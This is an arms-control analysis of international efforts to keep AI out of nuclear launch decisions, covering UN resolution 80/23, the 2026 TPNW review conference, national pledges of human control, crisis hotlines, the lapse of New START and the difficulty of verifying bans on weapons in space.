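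Russia also said that these discussions should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons, because they touch on extremely sensitive matters. Better drafting could not meet that objection, because Russia was rejecting the sponsors' basic claim. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish how a command system works, but a much weaker reason to keep other countries from asking whether a machine could start a launch.

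Pakistan made the most useful criticism. It said that the resolution does not cover risks outside NC3, where fully autonomous weapons and AI tools that advise commanders could cause a conflict to escalate. In South Asia, for example, software could recommend an attack on a base that houses both conventional and nuclear missiles. The resolution would not apply to that software, although its mistake could be as dangerous as one in a warning centre. Pakistan still voted for the paragraph on AI's technical limits and for keeping the subject on the agenda, so at least one nuclear-armed state accepted part of the sponsors' diagnosis.

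India said that AI could have positive effects in NC3 and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Japan praised Mexico's efforts but abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia had a similar complaint but voted in favour, saying that the text sent an important signal about the need for human control. Japan and Australia both depend on American nuclear protection but voted differently, so that dependence did not determine their votes. The sponsors could easily answer this criticism of the text's balance by acknowledging that AI might help to detect false alarms or warn leaders of a crisis earlier.

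Egypt, by contrast, regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it. The concessions did win votes elsewhere. Switzerland said it supported the text partly because Mexico had worked to focus and balance it.

### The subject in autumn 2026

The 2025 resolution put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026. States can therefore submit a new text, but the Assembly does not have to adopt one. In November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said in Madrid that his country was leading an initiative to ensure that AI never decides on the use of weapons of mass destruction (La Razón, 2026). He spoke only of the decision itself, whereas resolution 80/23 covers the systems that inform the decision and carry it out. Velasco was answering a question after a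 banking conference, so his shorter wording may not indicate a change of policy.

There was little room for agreement in the committee that autumn, even on a more cautious nuclear text. In late October the committee approved Japan's annual resolution on a world without nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Japan favours gradual steps and tries to keep the nuclear-armed states involved, but China, Russia and North Korea voted against its text, and the United States and France abstained.

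Austria had already criticised this approach in 2025, complaining that step-by-step disarmament had been stuck at the first step for nearly two decades and that Japan's draft ignored security concerns shared by a majority of states. The 2026 vote partly supports Austria's point, since milder language did not win over the governments it was meant to attract. But it did gain the support of 32 more countries than Mexico's resolution had in the Assembly the year before.

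### The first review of the TPNW

The TPNW parties returned to AI at the treaty's first review conference, chaired by Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, told delegates they were meeting at a dangerous moment. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February without a successor.

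In their final declaration, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase nuclear risks. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The declaration improves on resolution 80/23 by mentioning early warning, whereas the resolution refers only to command, control and communications. Specialists usually count early warning as part of these systems, but a government could argue that the resolution does not cover an AI model that sorts satellite data before any commander sees it. A false alarm would begin at that stage. The declaration's text covers this case, but far fewer states back the declaration than voted for the resolution.

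The parties made their demand for human control part of a larger demand for disarmament. They expressed alarm at the modernisation of nuclear arsenals, including new types of weapon, and said it was "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines immediately. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), rejected the idea that governments can manage such arsenals responsibly.

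Besides the 75 parties, 26 states that have signed but not ratified the treaty took part, and 46 others came as observers. Together they make up about three-quarters of the UN's members. All nine nuclear-armed states, which are the countries that would have to act, stayed away, although observers take on no obligations. Their governments may fear that attending even as observers would lend the treaty some legitimacy.

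Parke argued that the conference had influenced these governments anyway. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the conference, and France expanded its compensation law for test victims the week of the conference. Both governments knew that the parties would discuss help for victims, but the timing does not prove that the conference prompted either step. A government can also concede compensation for past tests much more easily than outside influence over its command system.

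The parties made more progress on work that did not need the nuclear-armed states. They agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with governments and organisations that offer to pay for help, but postponed an international trust fund for the same purpose.

### Whether such texts change anything

Critics object that a demand has no effect on a government that rejects it. France, India, Israel and Pakistan all told the First Committee in 2025 that the TPNW does not bind them. Israel and Pakistan added that it does not contribute to customary international law, which can bind states that never joined a treaty. The American delegation said that China and Russia's refusal to negotiate seriously is holding up disarmament, not a shortage of conferences and statements. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes resolution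 80/23 as a cautious step, limited by rivalry among the powers and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

Japan, which has particular authority as the only country to have suffered nuclear attack in war, also believes that only engagement with the nuclear-armed states can change reality. For that reason it voted against the Assembly's 2025 resolution on the TPNW, though it called the treaty important.

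Supporters can reply that outside pressure has changed nuclear behaviour before, and nuclear testing is their best example. Countries without nuclear weapons campaigned against tests for decades. In 1996 the General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament. By October 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but it was still not in force because several countries whose ratification it requires had not joined. Yet India, which has never signed, told the committee it maintains a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. Between 1999 and that debate, only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, most recently in 2017.

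The example also shows how slow and fragile such progress can be. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, less than two years after the Assembly adopted the treaty, and stopped only after those tests. In 2025 the United States voted against the annual resolution supporting the treaty and said it was not pursuing ratification. That autumn, Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reported withdrawals from other disarmament treaties and threats to resume testing.

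Two conditions that helped the test ban are missing for AI. Seismic stations can detect an underground explosion from far away, so a state that tests will probably be caught, but no instrument can show from outside whether a model is ranking targets in a command centre. The campaigners against testing also had something to trade, and in 1995 they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely as part of a package that included a promise to finish the test ban by 1996. The sponsors of resolution 80/23 offered the nuclear-armed states nothing in return for published policies.

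Mexico can cite the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco as a precedent. It led Latin American countries in negotiating the treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from their region. They also asked the five nuclear-weapon states to promise not to use nuclear weapons against them, and all five eventually ratified a protocol to that effect, some with conditions. Brazil still complains about the reservations that nuclear-weapon states have attached to such protocols. However, the Latin American countries started with a ban on their own territory, where they had the right to make the rules, whereas a demand about NC3 applies entirely to other countries' armed forces.

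The sponsors of resolution 80/23 are asking for what most nuclear-armed governments already say they want. India and Pakistan told the First Committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had pledged human control before the Assembly adopted the resolution, so it did not prompt their pledges. It may still make them harder to abandon, because a US president who dropped the American commitment would now be departing from a standard that 118 states have endorsed. The political damage would be modest, and a government that changed its software in secret would avoid it.

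## The case for limits set by the nuclear-armed states themselves

The nuclear-armed governments argue that people already control their weapons and that any further limits should come from the governments themselves. Only they know how their command systems work, they must keep much of that knowledge secret, and they are unlikely to respect limits that others impose. Most of them have pledged to keep their weapons under human control. The United States and Russia also made earlier agreements that help protect warning systems and satellites, though the main one on satellites expired in February 2026.

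### How the governments argue it

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the case most fully in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They accepted a "special charge to be responsible custodians" of nuclear weapons and called decisions on using them "sovereign". Mennesson and Harjani report that when the General Assembly took up resolution 80/23, Russia wanted the nuclear-weapon states to discuss the subject first, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect how AI could benefit command systems. Pakistan complained that the text overlooked how differently nuclear-armed states run their systems and how much they disclose about them.

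After signing a declaration with Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026, President Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Secrecy is a serious consideration with AI, because a government that published which sensors feed its warning software, and how it trained the software, would help an enemy deceive it. But secrecy does not explain why these governments have discussed the subject so little with each other. In early 2025 the P5 talks on nuclear risks did not cover AI, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American advocacy group. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* still found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply human control, although Russia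 was asking the Assembly to wait for such a discussion.

### The three-power commitment of 2022

The idea of a public promise came partly from an American commission on AI, which recommended in 2021 that the main nuclear powers affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain went first, promising in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. The three governments made their joint commitment on 29 July, in the paper on responsible practices they wrote for that August's NPT review conference.

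In January 2022 all five nuclear-weapon states declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The three Western governments said their paper was a way to carry out the declaration, but they also used it to condemn Russia's "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". Russia was therefore unlikely to sign the paper, whatever it thought of the paragraph on human control.

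Under that paragraph, the three governments will keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. This covers the warnings and advice that reach a president as well as the order itself. They also promised procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to launch land-based missiles within minutes. And they offered to help create secure links between the capitals of the five nuclear-weapon states.

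The United States and France reaffirmed the commitment before the 2026 review conference. In its May 2026 report, the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France cited the 2022 paper in its report. Britain's new government endorsed the same formula in September 2024, two months after taking office, at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. Britain does not appear to have withdrawn that endorsement.

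Congress has also written part of the policy into law. The defence act for 2025 declares that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A president cannot repeal this provision alone, so it is more durable than a commitment made in a conference paper. However, the phrase covers how a president's decisions are carried out, not the information on which they are based.

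### The US-Chinese affirmation of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open talks on the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That same month, an American arms control official publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western commitment. At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

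The wording is narrower than in 2022. It covers the decision but not the actions that inform it, so China has not promised to keep people in charge of the software used to warn its leaders that an attack is under way. But China had never before joined another nuclear-armed state in a statement of this kind, and it has always been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces.

Neither government has renounced the affirmation. The Trump administration has restated the American commitment as national policy. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. China's statement applies to military AI in general and is a looser promise about nuclear weapons than the one Xi made in Lima.

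### What each government has said

The table gives the most recent statement known for each state, mostly from the Arms Control Association.

| State | Position | Where it stated this |
|---|---|---|
| China | Humans take "ultimate responsibility"; weapons systems stay under human control | White paper, November 2025 |
| France | Repeats the 2022 commitment | NPT report, 2026 |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 |
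| Israel | No known statement | – |
| North Korea | No known statement on AI | – |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges others to endorse it | Submission to the UN on military AI |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | NPT report, 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Same formula as in 2022 | Seoul summit, September 2024 |
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases | NPT report, May 2026 |

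Russia's promise is recent and vague. In December 2024 Russia rejected terms such as "meaningful human control" as undefined, but the promise's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no clearer. Still, Russia has now made a public commitment about its own forces, which it did not do when the Western governments made theirs.

Israel does not confirm having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly describe how it controls them. North Korea is more worrying because a 2022 law requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers their command system. This may refer to standing orders for officers rather than an automated system. Either way, an attack on the command network could trigger a launch without any further decision by the leadership.

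### Hotlines and launch notifications

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to keep an accident from starting a war long before AI became a concern. They set up the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. The hotline carries written messages, which are harder to mistranslate than speech.

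A lesser-known agreement from 1971, which has no expiry date, fits the newer dangers better. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when such events could create a risk of nuclear war. A jammed early-warning satellite or malware in a radar network would plausibly count, and a false alarm from an AI system might too, if the system reported objects that nobody could identify.

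The obligation, however, is to report interference, not to refrain from it. It also falls on the victim, which may not want to admit during a crisis that part of its warning system has failed, and the attacker can always deny responsibility.

A 1989 agreement comes closer to a prohibition. It bars American and Soviet forces operating near each other in peacetime from interfering with command and control networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. The drafters had radio jamming in mind. The rule could arguably extend to a destructive cyberattack, but it would not cover an intrusion that only copied data.

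In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, which operate around the clock. A year later they promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. Officers who receive it can recognise a test when their satellites detect the launch, and can also check alarms from warning software against the notice.

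Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people monitoring the radars. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message did not reach the radar crews. They reported what looked like a missile from a submarine, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the case he would have used to order a nuclear strike. The radars then showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

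In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the system to cyber incidents, agreeing to exchange warnings through the risk reduction centres and opening a direct line between senior security officials. The Obama administration used the new arrangement in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election, which Russia denied. A hotline can carry an accusation or a reassurance quickly, but the recipient cannot use it to check whether the message is true. This limits its value more after a cyber intrusion than after a missile test, which both sides can watch.

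Other pairs of nuclear-armed states have fewer arrangements of this kind. China and Russia notify each other of missile launches under a 2009 agreement. China has no such agreement with the United States, though it notified Washington before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. India and Pakistan have had hotlines for decades and agreed in 2005 to notify each other before ballistic missile tests. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge the mistake. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately.

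### What ended with New START

American and Russian arms treaties also protected satellites. The two countries counted each other's missiles using what the treaties called national technical means, chiefly satellites that photograph bases and submarine yards. Beginning with the two agreements of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's. New START, which took effect in 2011, repeated the promise in Article X.

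The clause was binding, and both governments had a clear interest in keeping to it, since each wanted to watch the other. It also covered any method of interference, so blinding a camera satellite with a laser would have broken it, just as destroying the satellite would.

But the protection applied only to satellites checking compliance with the treaty, which excluded those that carry nuclear orders. Early-warning satellites were a doubtful case, because they record missile tests as well as watch for attacks, and the parties never published a list of protected satellites. The two governments also did not define interference or say whether hacking a ground station to read its data would count.

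When New START expired on 5 February 2026, three things lapsed:

- the limits of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side;
- the rules on inspections, data exchanges and notifications of changes in the forces;
- the duty not to interfere with monitoring satellites.

The second group had already stopped working. Inspections ended with the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would respect the limits. Russia may have considered the duty on satellites suspended from then on too. A similar clause in a 1974 treaty on the size of underground nuclear tests appears to remain in force, but it protects only the means of monitoring those tests.

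Russia offered to keep observing the numerical limits for another year, but the offer did not cover the satellite clause. At the 2026 NPT review conference, Russia and China urged Washington to consider it, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). The United States proposed "multilateral strategic stability talks" on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. China replied that it had "no interest", because it thought Washington wanted to shift responsibility for disarmament to others. After the conference, a Russian deputy foreign minister said the conditions for such talks were lacking.

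The lapse counts against the view that nuclear-armed states will honour limits they have chosen. Washington and Moscow honoured their promise on satellites for decades, then lost it because they could not agree about something else. They could restore it with a one-sentence statement from each, without settling how many warheads either may have.

### The American case against UN governance

In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. A year later it opposed a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare reports that the United States said the text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". He links the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

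The administration maintained this position in 2026. Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general.) At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

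The American objection to the 2025 resolution is exaggerated, since the resolution set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which could not control anything. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what such talks might lead to. Mennesson and Harjani think that four of the five nuclear-weapon states opposed resolution 80/23 because even a text without legal force can create expectations about how those states should behave. An American official might add that those expectations would put more pressure on a country with a free press than on China or Russia. But the United States had already accepted the central expectation in its own 2022 paper.

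The United States is open to some limits on military AI. It published its promise of human control in a report to a treaty conference, and in 2026 it was discussing safeguards with China. But it rejects a process in which 193 governments could shape the rules.

### American and Chinese contacts in 2026

Trump and Xi held three summits between May and November. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* explains that China proposed the phrase, which refers to politics and economics as much as to the military balance. The phrase is much broader than the usual meaning of strategic stability and commits neither side to anything about nuclear forces.

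The September summit in Washington produced more. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's official list of outcomes, and AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the White House's. Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

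The table separates what governments published after the September and November meetings from what leaders and officials said around them.

| Meeting | In writing | In speech |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi, Washington, 23–25 September | AI dialogue, AI incident channel, plan for a military memorandum | Xi: AI must always be under human control. Trump: wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 19 November | Chinese account only: Xi's call to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: the leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions |
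| Trump, Xi and Putin, Shenzhen, 19 November | Nuclear war "must never be fought"; a dialogue on nuclear risks | Putin: nobody will be forced to comply. Bessent: a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons |

Neither government has publicly defined an AI incident. Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mainly with AI agents that break into computer systems in the other country or cause serious physical or economic harm. Both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such events. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The planned military memorandum may be more useful for that, since officers, not software companies, would notice a fault in a warning centre.

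Bessent described the November understanding on television the day after the summit, and his versions differ in scope. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, also reports him saying that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. The two narrower versions would cover firing a nuclear missile but not classifying a satellite image as an incoming attack, which is the most likely source of an AI error.

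China's account of the same meeting does not confirm the agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for keeping AI under human control but does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The 2024 affirmation, which both governments published and which names nuclear weapons, is therefore still the two countries' firmest statement on the subject.

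The three leaders' declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The first three concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts. The last repeats the 2022 wording about nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it sets no date and does not mention AI, cyber operations or space. Even so, China, which in April had refused to join the strategic stability talks that Washington proposed, agreed in writing in November to discuss nuclear risks with both other powers. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, welcomed the words about nuclear war but told reporters that "we need much more than rhetoric".

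### Promises that others cannot enforce

Governments can withdraw these promises as easily as other voluntary commitments, and the United States reversed its position on the UN's military AI resolution in one year. The promise of human control has lasted better, through a change of president in Washington and of government in London, probably because no leader wants to hand the decision to a machine. Its weak point is the software that supports that decision. A government that believed its rival was getting faster warning from AI would be tempted to rely more on its own AI, and could do so while still affirming that humans decide.

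Outsiders could not tell whether a state was keeping its promise of human control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) observes that it is unclear what an inspector should look for, because states have not defined which actions must stay under human control. In the United States, Congress can question officials in secret and withhold funding. China and Russia have no comparable check, so an American president who kept the promise would have to trust that they were keeping theirs.

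Defenders of national statements reply that a promise can be useful without inspection. If it leads a ministry to write human control into its procurement rules and training, it lowers the risk whether or not a rival believes it. This is a good argument for making such promises, though they give the rival no reason to feel safer. Governments could partly reassure each other by privately describing how they test warning software and what officers do when its output conflicts with radar data. That would reveal less than a public account, and it would fit the Russian view that nuclear-armed states should talk among themselves first.

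The other 184 members of the United Nations would have no part in those conversations, although they too depend on the hotlines working. At the 2026 review conference, non-nuclear states could only ask the two parties to New START to replace it. Nuclear-armed states outside the main arrangements are also at risk. India has no part in the American-Chinese channel, although a crisis between the United States and China could lead China to ready missiles that can also reach Delhi.

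## Can limits on weapons in space be verified?

Verification (checking that states keep an agreement) looks easier in space than inside a nuclear command centre, because foreign governments can see satellites but not whether an officer or a program is making the judgements. Supporters of treaties and supporters of rules of behaviour disagree about how much that helps. The United States and its allies say nobody could verify a ban on placing weapons in orbit, because compliance would depend on what each satellite is for, whereas many countries would notice if a satellite blew up. Russia and China told the Conference on Disarmament in 2006 that verification would be difficult and expensive, and proposed agreeing on the ban first.

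### What tracking can and cannot establish

Ground radars measure the distance and speed of objects in low orbit, and telescopes follow higher ones by the sunlight they reflect. Trackers can calculate an object's orbit from a few sightings and predict where it will be next. If a satellite appears somewhere else, it has probably fired its engine, and the gap between prediction and sighting shows roughly how much it changed course. Trackers therefore tend to discover a manoeuvre after it has happened, sometimes days later if the satellite is in a high orbit.

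The strength of a satellite's radar echo and its brightness give a rough size, and a regular flicker suggests that the satellite is tumbling. Imaging radars, and satellites that photograph other satellites, can show solar panels, dishes and robotic arms. The rocket that launched the satellite sets an upper limit on the satellite's weight.

None of this reveals what is inside. A nuclear warhead does give off radiation, but very little. One containing four kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium emits something like 400,000 neutrons a second in all directions. To find how many would cross a detector of one square metre each second, divide that number by 4πr², where r is the distance in metres:

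- at 10 metres, about 320 a second;
- at one kilometre, one every 30 seconds or so;
- at 100 kilometres, one every three and a half days.

Cosmic rays constantly produce neutrons in an inspecting spacecraft, which would mask the weak neutron signal from a warhead. In a joint experiment on the Black Sea in 1989, a Soviet helicopter with neutron detectors found a warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser, but only from tens of metres away. A running nuclear reactor is much easier to detect. In the 1980s an American science satellite picked up gamma rays from Soviet reactor-powered satellites hundreds of kilometres away.

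An inspecting spacecraft would thus have to fly within tens of metres of a foreign satellite to check it for a warhead. The proposed rules of behaviour would forbid this without the owner's consent. Unless they made an exception for inspections, they would block one way of verifying the ban that the other camp proposes.

Intent is even harder to establish. In autumn 2026 the Russian satellite Cosmos 2612 manoeuvred near one operated by ICEYE, a Finnish company whose radar images have helped Ukraine. MeriTalk's *Space Force Chief Keeps Orbital Weapons Details Under Wraps* reports that the US Space Force tracked the approach and then worked with US Space Command to assess what it meant. General Douglas Schiess, who heads the Space Force, took it as a message that Russia has such a capability. It could also have been an inspection or a rehearsal for an attack. No country is known to have physically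 attacked another's satellite, according to The Standard's *US admission of orbital weapons seen as landmark moment*, so analysts have no real attack to compare it with.

A rule against unannounced approaches would not require anyone to determine why one spacecraft approached another. The European Union told the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026 that close approaches can seem threatening when nobody has explained them in advance (The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space, calls for urgent actions*).

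| Limit | Evidence of a breach | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive missile tests | Debris | High, and several countries could confirm it |
| No close approach without notice | Two orbits that converge, and no notice | Fairly high, but slower in high orbits |
| No jamming of satellites | Lost signal, location of the transmitter | Moderate, because the victim notices but may struggle to prove who did it |
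| No conventional weapons in orbit | The satellite's equipment and purpose | Low, unless somebody uses the weapon |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | Nuclear material on board | Low in orbit, better before launch |

On this evidence, the Western governments are right that rules of behaviour are easier to verify. But verification would rely on tracking data from sources that some states do not trust. The US military runs the largest tracking network and publishes a catalogue of orbits that omits its own secret satellites. Many of the companies that sell tracking data are American. If the United States accused China of an unannounced approach to a satellite, China could dismiss the data as biased, and most other governments could not check the accusation themselves.

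Russia says its own tracking is good enough to find weapons. After the United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it had weapons in orbit, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Washington had not told Moscow about them. He said they were nothing new to Russia, which follows and records such things, according to the Bulgarian news site Taralezh. If that is true, a determined government can learn more about a satellite than its orbit, presumably by combining tracking with spying. But Ryabkov did not identify the weapons, and a government cannot convince others with evidence it will not publish.

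### The alleged Russian nuclear weapon

In February 2024 the chairman of the US House Intelligence Committee, Mike Turner, publicly asked President Biden to declassify information about a "serious national security threat". The next day a White House spokesman, John Kirby, confirmed that it concerned an anti-satellite weapon Russia was developing. He said Russia had not deployed it and that doing so would violate the Outer Space Treaty. Officials soon made clear that they meant a nuclear device that would explode in orbit.

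The United States already knew what such an explosion could do. On 9 July 1962 it set off a 1.4-megaton warhead, roughly 90 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The test was called Starfish Prime. It did damage in three ways:

- Gamma rays hit the upper atmosphere and knocked electrons out of the air, which produced a strong electromagnetic pulse. In Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, it put out some 300 street lights and set off burglar alarms.
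- X-rays travelled straight out through space. They can damage any satellite in direct view of an explosion, and they weaken with distance.
- Electrons from the radioactive debris became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. Satellites on the far side of the planet flew through them again and again, and their solar panels and electronics deteriorated.

The trapped electrons did the most damage in orbit, and some of the radiation lasted for years. About two dozen satellites were in space at the time, and at least a third of those in low orbit failed over the following months, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite. Telstar 1, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test, stopped working for good within eight months.

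More than 10,000 satellites now operate, most of them in low orbits, and few are built to withstand this kind of radiation. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimated in 2001 that even a small device of 10 to 20 kilotons could disable every unprotected satellite in low orbit within weeks or months. Russia and China would lose their own low-orbit satellites too. The weapon is therefore a poor choice for ordinary warfare, but it might appeal to a government that depended on satellites less than its enemy did, or that wanted to threaten everybody at once.

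The weapon would threaten nuclear stability less directly. The older early-warning satellites orbit far above the worst of the radiation, and many are hardened. However, the United States is adding missile-tracking satellites in low orbit, and it could lose those along with much of the ordinary communications traffic that leaders would use to find out what had happened.

### Cosmos 2553

American officials linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched on 5 February 2022. The Russian defence ministry said the satellite would test new instruments under radiation. It flies about 2,000 kilometres up, where few other satellites operate because the natural radiation is strong.

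In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, then the State Department's senior arms control official, explained why Washington doubted this account. She said that no other spacecraft used that region, and radiation there was higher than in normal low orbits but too weak for the accelerated testing Russia described. Press reports, citing officials, described the satellite as a research craft for the weapon programme. US officials did not say that it carried a nuclear weapon.

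Independent analysts have suggested that the satellite is at least partly for radar reconnaissance. In April 2025 Reuters reported that it appeared to have been spinning out of control. The American company LeoLabs had inferred this from radar data and images taken by another satellite. Slingshot Aerospace, which uses telescopes, had also seen the satellite's brightness change, but thought the satellite later steadied.

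Private companies could work out the satellite's orbit and even detect that it was tumbling, but the public still had three explanations of its purpose. Stewart's argument about radiation is reasonable evidence against the Russian explanation, but it does not show that the satellite is connected to a weapon, since a radar satellite might also use an unusual orbit. The rest of the American case depends on intelligence that the US government has not published.

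Russia denied the allegation. President Putin said in February 2024 that Russia had always opposed putting nuclear weapons in space, and his then defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that Russia had no such weapons and that the Americans knew it. The denial and the allegation could both be true, because Kirby had said the weapon was still in development.

### The votes of 2024

On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan put a draft resolution to the Security Council. It affirmed the duty in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. It also urged states not to develop nuclear weapons designed to be placed there, which went beyond the treaty, as the treaty does not mention development. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the draft.

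Before the vote, Russia and China had proposed an amendment calling for measures to keep all weapons out of space. It needed nine votes but received seven, with seven against and one abstention. Russia then put the same idea in its own draft, which failed by the same count on 20 May, with Switzerland abstaining.

Russia argued that Washington had singled out weapons of mass destruction, which the treaty already bans, to avoid limits on other weapons. That is a good reason to propose a wider text, but it does little to justify vetoing one that repeats a duty Russia says it accepts. The request not to develop such weapons may have mattered more to Russia's decision. A government with a research programme would have had trouble supporting that request, but so would one that simply refused to endorse an American accusation.

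At the May meeting the American delegate, Robert Wood, accused Russia of launching another anti-satellite weapon four days earlier, into the same orbit as an American government satellite. Russia denied this too. Other members could have confirmed the orbit from public data, but not that the Russian satellite was a weapon.

The question then moved to the General Assembly, where Russia had no veto. In December 2024 the Assembly reaffirmed the ban by 167 votes to 4. Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria voted against it, and Belarus, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Lebanon and Nicaragua abstained, according to United Nations records. The resolution called for further measures "with effective verification" but included no method for checking satellites.

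### A ban without inspectors

The case exposes gaps in Article IV, which has been law since 1967. A state may design a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, build it and keep it beside a launch pad without breaking the treaty. Even if the American allegation was entirely accurate, Russia had not violated Article IV by February 2024. Exploding the device in space would break a different agreement, the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests there, but by then the satellites would be lost.

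The Outer Space Treaty gives no party the right to inspect a satellite in orbit. Article XII lets parties visit each other's stations and vehicles on a reciprocal basis, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. A government that suspects a satellite breaches the treaty can ask for consultations or go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

Washington accepted this in 1967, when bombs in orbit were costlier and less accurate than missiles on the ground and cheating would have gained little. In the 1980s, American negotiators called verification effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A few hidden missiles among a thousand would not be militarily significant, but a single nuclear device in low orbit might be. The standard is therefore much harder to meet for such a device than it was for missiles.

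The ban is still useful. It let the United States name the rule that deployment would break, and Putin responded by denying the plan instead of claiming a right to it. The reaffirmation by 167 states made deployment more politically damaging, above all because so many of them own or depend on satellites. China's abstention was also a warning sign for Moscow, since a nuclear burst would destroy Chinese satellites. However, the ban cannot reassure anyone that the device is not already in orbit.

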